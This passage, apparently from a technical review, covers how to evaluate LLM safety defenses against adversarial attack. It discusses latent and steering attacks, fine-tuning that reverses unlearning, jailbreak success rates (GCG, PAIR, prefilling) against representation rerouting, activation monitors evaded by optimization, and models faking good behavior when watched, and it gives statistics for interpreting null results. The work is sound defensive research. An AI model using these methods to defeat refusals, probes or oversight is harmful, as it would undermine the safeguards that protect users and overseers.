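One of the 13 defenses combined several models, four loss terms and a detector. Its developers had attacked all the parts together, but the attack failed even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms much affected the result. They attacked that term, imitated the scores of normal images to get past the detector, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1%. Attacking every part at once had made the search harder than necessary, although it is usually good advice.

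Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that search optimized against an activation monitor can defeat it even when it passes fixed tests, although some kinds of probe held up better than others.

### Random noise in 4,096 dimensions

Random perturbations measure general fragility. As attacks they are very weak, for the same geometric reason that random guessing rarely gets past a linear probe. Let *w* be a direction in latent space along which the model would fail, and *u* a random direction, both of length 1. The cosine between them, *u · w*, is the distance that a step of length 1 along *u* moves the activation along *w*. In *d* dimensions, the squares of *u*'s components along *d* perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random direction favors none of them, so each square averages 1/*d*, and

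typical cosine = 1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

If a perturbation of size *r* along *w* is just enough to cause a failure, a typical random perturbation needs a size of about 64*r* to move the activation as far in that direction. Half of all random perturbations also move the activation away from the failure.

Sampling more random directions improves the attack only slowly. The best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.05 with *w*, and the best of a million has a cosine of about 0.08. Even after a million tries, the attacker needs a perturbation about 13 times as large as necessary.

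Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version of this result. Suppose an attacker picks *m* random directions and then finds the best possible combination of them. If the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer has size *r*, the attacker will need one of about

√(d/m) · r.

With *m* = 41, or 1% of 4,096, the factor is 10. A careful search over 41 random directions therefore beats a million random guesses, which is why directed attacks are much stronger than noise.

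The result is exact, up to constants, when the boundary between answers is flat. For a curved boundary, Fawzi and colleagues had to assume that it bends very little. For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, their theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 20,000 times the distance to the boundary. Even so, their estimates matched experiments on image classifiers well. An earlier calculation in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a smaller but still large gap, with a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to the worst-case change.

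The 1/64 rule may not give the right numbers for refusals. Gu and colleagues' random vectors, which were as large as the activation itself, often broke Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its weakest layer. If the boundary were flat, a well-aimed vector with less than 2% of the activation's norm should have had the same effect. But Jiang and colleagues' latent attack could use up to 6% and rarely worked on the original Llama 3.2 3B. The models and methods differ, and that attack may have missed failures. Very large noise may also disrupt refusals in a way that has little to do with moving along one direction.

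*Angular Steering* (2025) also provides direct evidence that random directions control language models poorly. Its method changes a model's behavior by rotating its activations within a plane. Replacing one of the two directions that define the plane with a random one made control noticeably worse in most models, though not in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

If small random noise makes a model fail, the evaluator can report a serious problem without trying a stronger attack. Withstanding the noise is very little evidence of robustness, so noise is more useful as a control than as an attack.

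### Steering and optimized latent attacks

Steering tests whether one direction controls a behavior across many requests. Success shows that the direction affects the behavior, but the direction's label may still be wrong. *PRISM* (2026) examined claims that models fake good behavior when they believe they are being monitored. A control direction learned only from refusals changed the models' compliance at least as much as the direction that was supposed to represent this faking.

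Directions with harmless labels can also affect safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors often overlap with the direction that controls refusal, and that using them changes the success rate of attacks. A developer who steers a model toward a seemingly harmless trait should therefore repeat the safety tests with the steering switched on.

A failure to steer a model is weak evidence by itself, because the method may not work on that model at all. *PRISM* therefore first runs a *positive control*, a change that should work if the method does. On a Llama model, removing the refusal direction raised compliance by 28.6 percentage points, so later failures to steer that model were informative. The positive control failed on a Qwen model, so *PRISM* treats the steering results there as descriptive only. Even after a successful positive control,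 a failure rules out only the directions that the evaluator tried.

An optimized latent attack searches separately for each request and can combine thousands of directions, which is how it exposed weaknesses in Jiang and colleagues' dissociated models that ordinary prompts had missed. If the attack beats its random control, the model has a weakness in specific directions within the perturbation budget. If an attack that has already passed tests of its strength fails, that is good evidence that the model resists perturbations of that size at those layers and tokens, but it doesn't settle whether the model also resists adversarial prompts.

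### Whether resisting latent attacks implies resisting text

A model that withstands latent attacks may still fail against prompts, even though every prompt affects the model's answer through activations. Let *x* be a harmful request and *T* the set of all texts that an attacker might send instead. As before, *f* is the part of the model below the attacked layer and *g* the part above it. B(x, ε) is the set of activations within distance ε of f(x), where ε is the attack budget.

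1. *Containment*: for every text x′ in *T*, f(x′) lies in B(x, ε).
2. *Latent robustness*: for every activation *h* in B(x, ε), g(h) is safe.
3. Therefore g(f(x′)) is safe for every text x′ in *T*.

The logic is valid, and a latent attack tests the robustness premise. Containment is the weak premise. Two activations with the same norm *N* and a cosine of *c* are √(2(1 − c)) · N apart, so a budget of 10% of the norm covers only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.995. Even two wordings whose activations have a cosine of 0.9 are about 45% of the norm apart. Longer texts add another difficulty because they have tokens with no counterpart in the original request.

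Raising the budget until it includes the activations from every text creates the opposite problem. Unrelated activations, with a cosine similarity of zero, are 141% of the norm apart, and a budget that large also includes a vast number of activations that no text produces. A model could fail on those without giving any chatbot user an advantage.

*MixAT* (2025) provides evidence that containment fails in practice. The researchers tried several text attacks on models that earlier methods had trained to resist perturbations. At least one attack succeeded on 90% of harmful requests for an undefended Llama 3 8B. Training against perturbed token embeddings lowered this rate only to 82.5%. Two versions trained against perturbed activations had rates of 40% and 67.5%.

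On the embedding-trained model, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests, while PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising the prompt, succeeded on 70%. An evaluator who used only a latent attack and GCG could easily have concluded that this model was safe. However, *MixAT* doesn't report whether the trained models withstood every perturbation within their training budgets. Some of the text that broke them may have been within those budgets, in which case their latent robustness failed.

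A second experiment makes containment the more likely explanation. *MixAT*'s own method rewords each harmful request persuasively and centers the perturbations on the new wording, which moves the budget to a different part of the latent space. Training Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, this way lowered the share of requests that at least one attack could break to 15%. Training on reworded requests without perturbations left it at 77.5%, and two versions with perturbations around the original wording left it at 67.5% and 70%. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that only 40 requests were tested, but the differences are large. An evaluator can likewise start the latent attack from many different wordings of each request.

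Conversely, a latent failure does not prove that a dangerous prompt exists. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can match exactly. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of those points has zero probability of producing another. The proof covers random vectors and the usual kind of steering vector, which is the difference between two average activations. Even a vector designed to produce a match at one token will almost surely fail to produce one at the next.

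The researchers also tried to work backward from activations to prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their method recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they forced it to choose the closest tokens, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt normally.

An attacker doesn't need an exact match, so the theorem is less decisive than it sounds. A random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has infinitely many decimal places, but 0.4183 may be close enough in practice. Prompts may not come that close to steered activations, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work. A prompt can also cause the same harmful answer through quite different activations. In one of their experiments, adding more examples of harmful answers to the prompt eventually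 stopped the model from refusing, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

Their comparison of attacks shows both possibilities. Steering broke 99% of refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and prefilling the answer with one compliant word worked 92.8% of the time. On a version with latent adversarial training, steering still worked 91% of the time, but prefilling never did, so the success of steering on that model was a poor guide to whether prefilling would work. Prefilling one word is a very simple attack, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues had already found prompts that got past a model with the same kind of training. A successful latent attack is therefore best treated as a reason to search harder for a prompt that works.

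### How well tampering predicts text attacks

Even without containment, latent attacks could be useful if models that resist them also tend to resist text attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 65 related models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The knowledge was biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method's training run and added one model released by other researchers.

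Each model faced 11 attacks. Five searched for text, and six changed the model's embeddings, activations or weights. An attack succeeded if it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge. Each attack had to find a single change that worked for every question, which made it harder to raise the score just by forcing particular answers.

The 11 attacks gave closely related results. In a principal component analysis, three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, so three numbers per model would be enough to reconstruct most of the results. The text attacks were especially similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between them. After running two or three text attacks, an evaluator would probably learn more from a different kind of attack than from another text attack. However, all 65 models came from one original model, and most were snapshots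 of the same eight training runs. A more varied set of models might need more components.

Fine-tuning was the most useful attack for setting an upper estimate. Che and colleagues took the better of two kinds, one that updates all the weights and one that trains a small add-on. It matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a stricter check, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a text attack it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

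The upper estimate can be far too high. A model unlearned with one method, representation noising, scored 29% on the test, where guessing would score about 25%. The best text attack raised the score to 30%, and the best tampering attack, which used fine-tuning, raised it to 65%, close to the original model's 70%. The unlearning had largely failed against anyone with access to the weights. But the text attacks gave almost no reason for concern about chatbot users, and the fine-tuning result would have been a very misleading forecast of what those users could elicit.

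A low score after fine-tuning would be more informative, but it was rare. Only the TAR method's best version stayed below 40% after every attack. It scored 0.12 for conversation quality, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so the training had damaged much more than its knowledge of biology.

Latent attacks, embedding attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to succeed on the same models as the five text attacks. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's secret attack, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained clearly related to it. This result is a reason to be cautious about using latent attacks to predict new text attacks, since the secret attack was the closest in the study to one nobody had foreseen.

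Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's worst result under text attacks from its results on a few other attacks. When they used four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from *r* = 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, and the comparison favors including tampering attacks. It sets the best combination of text attacks against the best combination of any attacks, and since the second set of options includes all of the first, its best score could hardly be lower. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average result under text attacks.

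It is also unclear how far the findings apply to refusals. The researchers repeated the work on nine other versions of the same Llama model, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on eight of the nine. The results of tampering and text attacks were not clearly correlated, but nine models are too few to settle the question.

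For this part of the study, the company Haize Labs supplied a stronger text attack that works over several turns of conversation. Its success correlated with that of the tampering attacks, but the tampering attacks were not usually more successful. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful rough guide to what simple text attacks can achieve, but not a reliable upper limit for the best ones.

### Fine-tuning as a threat in its own right

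If attackers can download the model, they can fine-tune it, so fine-tuning tests a realistic attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with nine tampering attacks. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated how willing, specific and convincing the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including versions with latent adversarial training and representation rerouting.

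The limit on lost ability matters because fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests while leaving it too damaged to give useful answers. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful answered only 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%. An evaluator who ignored this drop would have counted a badly damaged model as dangerous.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples was much more effective than changing embeddings. Different kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced average harm ratings between 0.76 and 0.84, while the embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If attackers can change the weights, a failed latent attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, even though both kinds of attack need access to the model's internals.

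An attack's settings can also determine whether a defense appears to work. Booster is a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. After Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a deliberately weakened attack, it lowered that attack's harm rating on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. With the attack at full strength, the rating was at least 0.82 in every test of Booster and the other defense they had tuned this way.

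### Evidence by threat model

The table ranks the searches by how much it means when they find nothing.

| What the attacker can do | Strongest evidence | Useful support | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type prompts into a chatbot | Adaptive text search by several automated methods and by people who know the defense | Latent attacks that start from many wordings; fine-tuning that recovers little from a model that still works well | Fixed prompts, transferred attacks, random noise |
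| Hide instructions in material that an agent reads | The same adaptive search, run on the complete agent with its tools | Adaptive search against a separate detector | Fixed sets of known injections |
| Fine-tune the model through the developer's service | Fine-tuning within the service's rules, followed by adaptive text search | Latent attacks on the fine-tuned model | Any test of the model before fine-tuning |
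| Change activations but not weights | Optimized latent attacks at every allowed layer and token, after tests of their strength | Steering in several directions, with a positive control | Steering in one direction, random noise |
| Download the model and change anything | Fine-tuning with many settings and a check for lost ability | Optimized latent attacks | Text attacks, and any test of a probe that the attacker can delete |

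## What a search that finds nothing supports

An evaluator can choose a search that suits the attacker in the claim, check the search's strength, and still find no failures. That result can support an upper limit on how common failures are, but it can't show that none exist.

### From no failures to a failure rate

If every test has the same chance *p* of failing and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 tests and a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A defense that fails more than 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The general formula for the bound is

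1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and attackers look for failures in regions that the tests rarely sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an extreme case in which every failure lies in a region that the tests almost never sample but users visit constantly. The measured failure rate is then close to zero, while the real one is close to 100%.

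Related prompts also weaken the bound. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Under a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for this situation, the bound rises from 1% to 2%. A judge that catches only half of the harmful answers would also double the bound.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who keeps trying can become likely to succeed even when the failure rate is only 0.1% per attempt. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For each failure rate, the table shows this risk alongside Kaur's calculation of how many tests must all pass to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

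| Failure rate per attempt | Tests needed, with no failures | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1% |

The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in 1,000 tries, or that one prompt in 1,000 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds one that works will succeed every time they reuse it.

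The risk from an attack with several steps also depends on whether a failed attempt sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 1% chance of success, and the attacker has 100 attempts in total, each at a single step. The chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure means starting again, and 1.8% if the attacker keeps all earlier progress.

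*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a test without successes supports when failures erase an attacker's progress and when they don't. In its example, ten attempts at each of four steps all fail. These results support, with 97.5% confidence, the conclusion that the attacker's chance of finishing all four steps stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if they erase none. Both figures assume that the attacker's chance of success at each step is never higher than it was in the tests, which the tests can't verify.

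### When each attempt depends on the last

An adaptive search violates the independence assumption because each attempt builds on earlier ones. One bad idea can lead to 1,000 failed attempts in a row, so 1,000 failures may be little more informative than one. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial is independent only if it starts over with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. If ten such campaigns all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a campaign's success rate is at most 26%.

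A failed campaign may still be strong evidence if the campaign was much more likely to break a weak defense than an acceptable one. Suppose it would break 90% of unacceptably weak defenses and 10% of acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as likely against an acceptable defense as against a weak one (90% versus 10%), and two failed campaigns are 81 times as likely. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one such campaign if it were used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable defenses, its failure would favor the acceptable defense by only 1.5 to 1.

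These rates are invented, and an evaluator would have to measure them. The evaluator can estimate the first rate by planting weaknesses. The second is harder to estimate because it requires defenses that the evaluator already knows are acceptable.

An evaluator can also recover independence by running the adaptive search, freezing the best version of the attack, and drawing fresh prompts from it. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) tests a fixed paraphrase generator this way, with samples drawn independently of those in the search. If 300 fresh prompts all fail, the 1% bound applies to the frozen attack, but not to an attacker who keeps adapting it.

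### Success against effort

An evaluator can plot the share of requests broken against the attempts or computation used on each, instead of reporting only the final number. If the curve is still rising when the search ends, the search stopped too soon to show what a more patient attacker could do.

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, for example, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) attacked FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text, by paraphrasing 185 sentences. With four paraphrases per sentence, at most 11% of the sentences had one that changed the model's answer. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases, and to 39% with all the available ones, usually about 35, and it was still rising at that point.

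A flat curve is harder to interpret. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The attack breaks 50.0% of the requests after 50 attempts and 50.5% after 100, so the evaluator might reasonably conclude that the search is finished. After 10,000 attempts, the figure is 82%. Plotting effort on a logarithmic scale helps because it shows whether a tenfold increase in attempts makes a difference, but the evaluator still has to run those attempts.

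A coverage curve can also flatten because something is blocking the search, so a plateau is a poor signal to stop. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes research on such blockers in *fuzzing*, which means testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

When a search has no successes, the curve stays at zero. The evaluator should then plot something graded, such as the lowest probe score that any harmful answer has reached. It also helps to compare the search's effort with the effort the same attack needed to find planted weaknesses. If half of those took more than 400 attempts, a search that stopped at 500 could easily have missed a real one.

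### How often new kinds still appear

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing. Each test input is like an animal, and each kind of program behavior is like a species. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

U = f₁ / n,

where *f₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of tests. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

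Suppose an evaluator sorts a model's answers to 10,000 attack prompts by the kind of behavior they show, and 50 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate of U, the probability that the next test shows a new kind, is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so a new kind should appear after about 200 more tests. If none of the answers was a failure, every possible failure belongs to a kind that hasn't appeared yet. Böhme therefore also treats U as an upper bound on the failure rate.

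If the 10,000 tests are independent, the simple formula gives a much tighter limit, 0.03%, than the Good–Turing estimate does. The Good–Turing estimate also has sampling error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points for 10,000 tests and 30 points for 300. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to find anything new than for setting a limit. It also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the answers, since every answer is unique if the categories are narrow enough.

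Böhme's method assumes that the chance of encountering each kind stays roughly constant, but a fuzzer that learns from its results changes those chances. In tests on six programs, the estimates still became more accurate as the fuzzer ran longer. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites later work that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from their results.

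### Checking the results along the way

Evaluators like to look at results as they arrive, and an ordinary confidence bound is unreliable if they use those results to decide whether to keep testing. Suppose an evaluator plans to run 29 tests because passing all of them would bound the failure rate at 10%. One test fails, so the evaluator runs 17 more, because one failure in 46 would support the same bound. Each rule has an error rate below 5% when used alone, but a defense that fails 10% of the time would pass one or the other 7.2% of the time.

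Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that allows the evaluator to check after every test. It treats testing as a series of bets that the next test will not reveal a new kind of failure. In a simplified version, the evaluator starts with $1 and multiplies it after each test by

1 + λ(u − z),

where *u* is the risk to rule out, λ is the size of the bet (between 0 and 1), and *z* is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. As long as the chance of a new kind is *u* or more, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches $20 and report, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below *u*.

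With *u* at 1% and λ at 0.5, this takes 601 tests if no new kinds appear. Each new kind roughly halves the money, and winning it back takes about 137 more tests. Li and colleagues' full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so a run of early discoveries does less damage.

Researchers used recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds, to test a method for bounding the chance of a new kind of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that this chance was below 10%, assuming every label was correct. Another version, which relied mostly on a cheap automated judge and checked some of its labels, needed only 896 checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

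The method covers only new kinds of failure and assumes the developer can deal with the known ones. If dealing with them means retraining the defense, the earlier tests evaluated a different system, and the count should start again. The tests must also come from the distribution of real use, or from one that differs from it in a known way. Nobody knows the distribution of future attacks, so the guarantee is much more useful for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

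### Forecasting rare behavior

If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal, which doesn't show how likely the model was to comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) directly measure the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest in a much larger one.

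The method converts each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have a probability p of at least 0.0001 of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by 0.75 again, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. Someone who sent that last prompt 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, even though the original test may not have produced any.

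Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one prewritten harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores other ways of giving the same help. A smaller test sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

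A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer that a defense will probably fail at scale, but too rough to support a claim that it won't. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. With representation rerouting, the forecast should use complete answers rather than harmful opening lines, because those openings may lead only to gibberish.

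### Mapping failure regions

An attack usually stops at the first failure or collects many similar ones. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method for mapping the whole region of inputs that cause failure. ATLAS fits a statistical model that predicts how close each input is to causing a failure, and corrects it using a separate random sample. It then tests inputs both near the predicted edge of the failure region and inside it, updates the model, and repeats.

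The first tests of ATLAS used mathematical functions where failures filled 5% of the space. With 100 dimensions and 650 queries, its map included between 19% and 41% of the true failure region, depending on the function. This was better than two earlier methods, but the map still missed most of the failures. Without the correction step, the map for one function included only 0.2% of the failure region, so an evaluator who assumed the rest of the space was safe would have missed almost all the failures.

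Gibson and colleagues also tested ATLAS on image classifiers by searching the latent space of a separate image generator. On a classifier of handwritten digits, ATLAS found fewer failures than the SignHunter attack (174 against 255 on average), but its failures were much less tightly clustered. This makes ATLAS useful for describing a weakness an evaluator has already found. It is less promising for supporting a null result on a language model, where activations can have 4,096 dimensions and failures may fill far less than 5% of the space.

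### When a finite search covers a continuous space

A search can try only a finite number of the infinitely many perturbations available to a latent attacker. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari worked out when a search that finds no successful attack also rules out success with the perturbations it didn't try. They assume that the model responds almost linearly to small changes and that its answer depends on which side of a flat boundary the activation falls. Every point within the budget, except for a thin outer layer, must also be close to one that the search tried.

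If the largest gap is 10% of the budget, a search that finds nothing rules out successful perturbations up to 80% of the budget. In general, if the largest gap is a fraction *g* of the budget, the search rules them out up to a fraction 1 − 2*g* of the budget.

No evaluator can test enough points to cover a latent space. Leaving no gap larger than 10% takes at least 9^q points in *q* dimensions, which is about 3.5 billion points for ten dimensions and a number with more than 3,900 digits for 4,096.

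If the direction that leads most quickly to the boundary is known, the search has to cover only one line, and five evenly spaced points are enough to rule out failures up to 90% of the budget. This is why a gradient attack on a linear probe can be convincing after very few steps. But this shortcut works only as far as the linear approximation holds. For FinBERT, the approximation predicted that about 97% of the sentences could be attacked successfully at the largest budget, while actual paraphrases succeeded on 39%. Gaps in the search and errors in the approximation both contributed to the difference.

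### Certified bounds

A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the result. For a linear probe with the score *w · h + b* and a threshold of zero, this takes one line of algebra. No change to *h* smaller than

|w · h + b| / ‖w‖

can move the score across the threshold. If the attacker acts at an earlier layer, the proof must also limit how much the layers in between can magnify a change. Suppose it can show only that each layer at most doubles the change. After 15 layers the limit is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and the certified radius shrinks by that factor, even if no real perturbation grows nearly so much.

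Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's results show how cautious such limits can be. One of their certificates for FinBERT allows for the activation's largest movement in any direction, even one that doesn't lead toward the boundary. The radius it certified was typically between an eleventh and a fifth of the radius they got by considering only movement toward the boundary. Both radii rely on the linear approximation, so neither is a full proof for the real model.

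*Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to the activation many times and takes a majority vote of the answers, without analyzing the layers. If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σ and at least 99% of noisy copies give the same answer, no perturbation smaller than 2.33σ can change the vote. If 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, we can be 95% confident that the 99% condition holds.

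High dimensions make this difficult too. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise typically has a norm of 64σ, about 27 times the certified radius. To certify a budget of 10% of the activation's norm, the noise would have to be nearly three times as large as the activation itself. With FinBERT's 768 dimensions, it would still be 1.2 times as large. Gu and colleagues often broke a model's refusals with random vectors only as large as the activation. The certificate also applies to the majority vote rather than the original model, so the developer would have to deploy the vote.

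Even a perfect certificate for activations does not necessarily cover text inputs, because rewording a prompt can move its activations outside the certified radius, just as it can move them outside a latent attack's budget. To support a claim about chatbot users, the evaluator would also have to prove that the activations for every relevant prompt stay within the radius.

### A stopping rule to write in advance

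The example claim for a probe against cyberattacks gave the attacker 500 attempts at each of 200 goals, and required the defense to hold for at least 90% of them. A rule for testing that claim might read:

Before the search, the attack must exploit at least 95% of the planted weaknesses within 500 attempts each. If it doesn't, we improve the attack and draw no conclusion about the defense. We then choose 46 of the 200 goals at random and run a separate campaign of 500 attempts on each, with no information carried over between campaigns. We complete all 46 campaigns regardless of the early results. Two specialists read every answer that the judge marks as harmful, and the 20 others in each campaign that it rates closest to harmful. If the defense fails on at most one goal, we report with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds on at most 10% of the goals. If it fails on two or more, we report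 that the test did not support that claim. If the defense changes, we restart the test.

The rule counts goals rather than attempts, so the attempts within a campaign can depend on one another. If the attack could beat the defense on more than 10% of the goals, it would succeed on at most one of the 46 goals less than 5% of the time. The evaluator could instead plan for 29 goals and allow no successful attacks, but then a single success would end the test without supporting the claim.

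The judge's mistakes remain the weakest part of the rule. Even if the specialists read 1,000 random answers that the judge had passed and found nothing harmful, up to about 0.3% of the passed answers could still be harmful. With the 23,000 answers the campaigns produce, that is nearly 70 harmful answers, enough to reverse the result if they came from different goals. The specialists should test the judge on known harmful answers before the search begins, and read many more of the answers if it misses any.

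## Two published evaluations checked step by step

An evaluator can ask the same questions about someone else's published evaluation. Researchers have retested representation rerouting, a method from 2024, with results that seem to contradict one another. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are in use as a safeguard in 2026, and their developers have published error rates for nine kinds of text.

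### How rerouting changes a model

Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of a chat model and train a second copy on two sets of text. One set contains harmful answers written by a model with no safety training. The other contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound harmful. Training minimizes

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖k − k′‖,

where *h* and *h′* are the frozen and trained models' activations on harmful text, and *k* and *k′* are their activations on ordinary text.

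The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If *h* is (3, 4) and *h′* is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and training pushes *h′* away from *h*. Once *h′* reaches (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and training stops pushing it. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

The weights on the two terms change during training. At step *t* of *T*, c₁ is α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ is αt/2T. For Llama 3, α is 10, so the weights go from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5. Training therefore starts by disrupting the harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on preserving the ordinary ones. It targets layers 10 and 20 and takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

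A model that already refuses well is harder to reroute because it refuses harmful requests, which leaves few harmful activations to change. Zou and colleagues got around this by removing the requests from the harmful set and keeping only the answers.

The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer, so a rerouted model can start to comply and then produce gibberish.

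### What the original tests covered

Zou and colleagues claimed that rerouting prevents harmful output even under powerful attacks that weren't used in training. In their conclusion, they limited this claim to single-turn conversations, where the attacker sends one message. They didn't name a failure rate that would refute the claim.

They tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with nine attacks. The table shows how often each one succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

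| Attack | Original model | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts automatically | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompts transferred from other models | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation into six languages | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
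| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering | 91.2% | 8.7% |

The two zeros are the least informative results in the table. AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks worked less often against the original model than simply asking did, so their failure against the rerouted model is almost no evidence of robustness. The results for prefilling and steering are much more informative because both attacks nearly always worked before rerouting.

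This test suite is broad for its time. Zou and colleagues also tested an image-reading model on 133 harmful image-text pairs and an agent on 100 harmful tool-use requests. They measured the effect on ordinary users too. The rerouted Llama refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests, up from 2.2%, while its conversation quality score barely changed.

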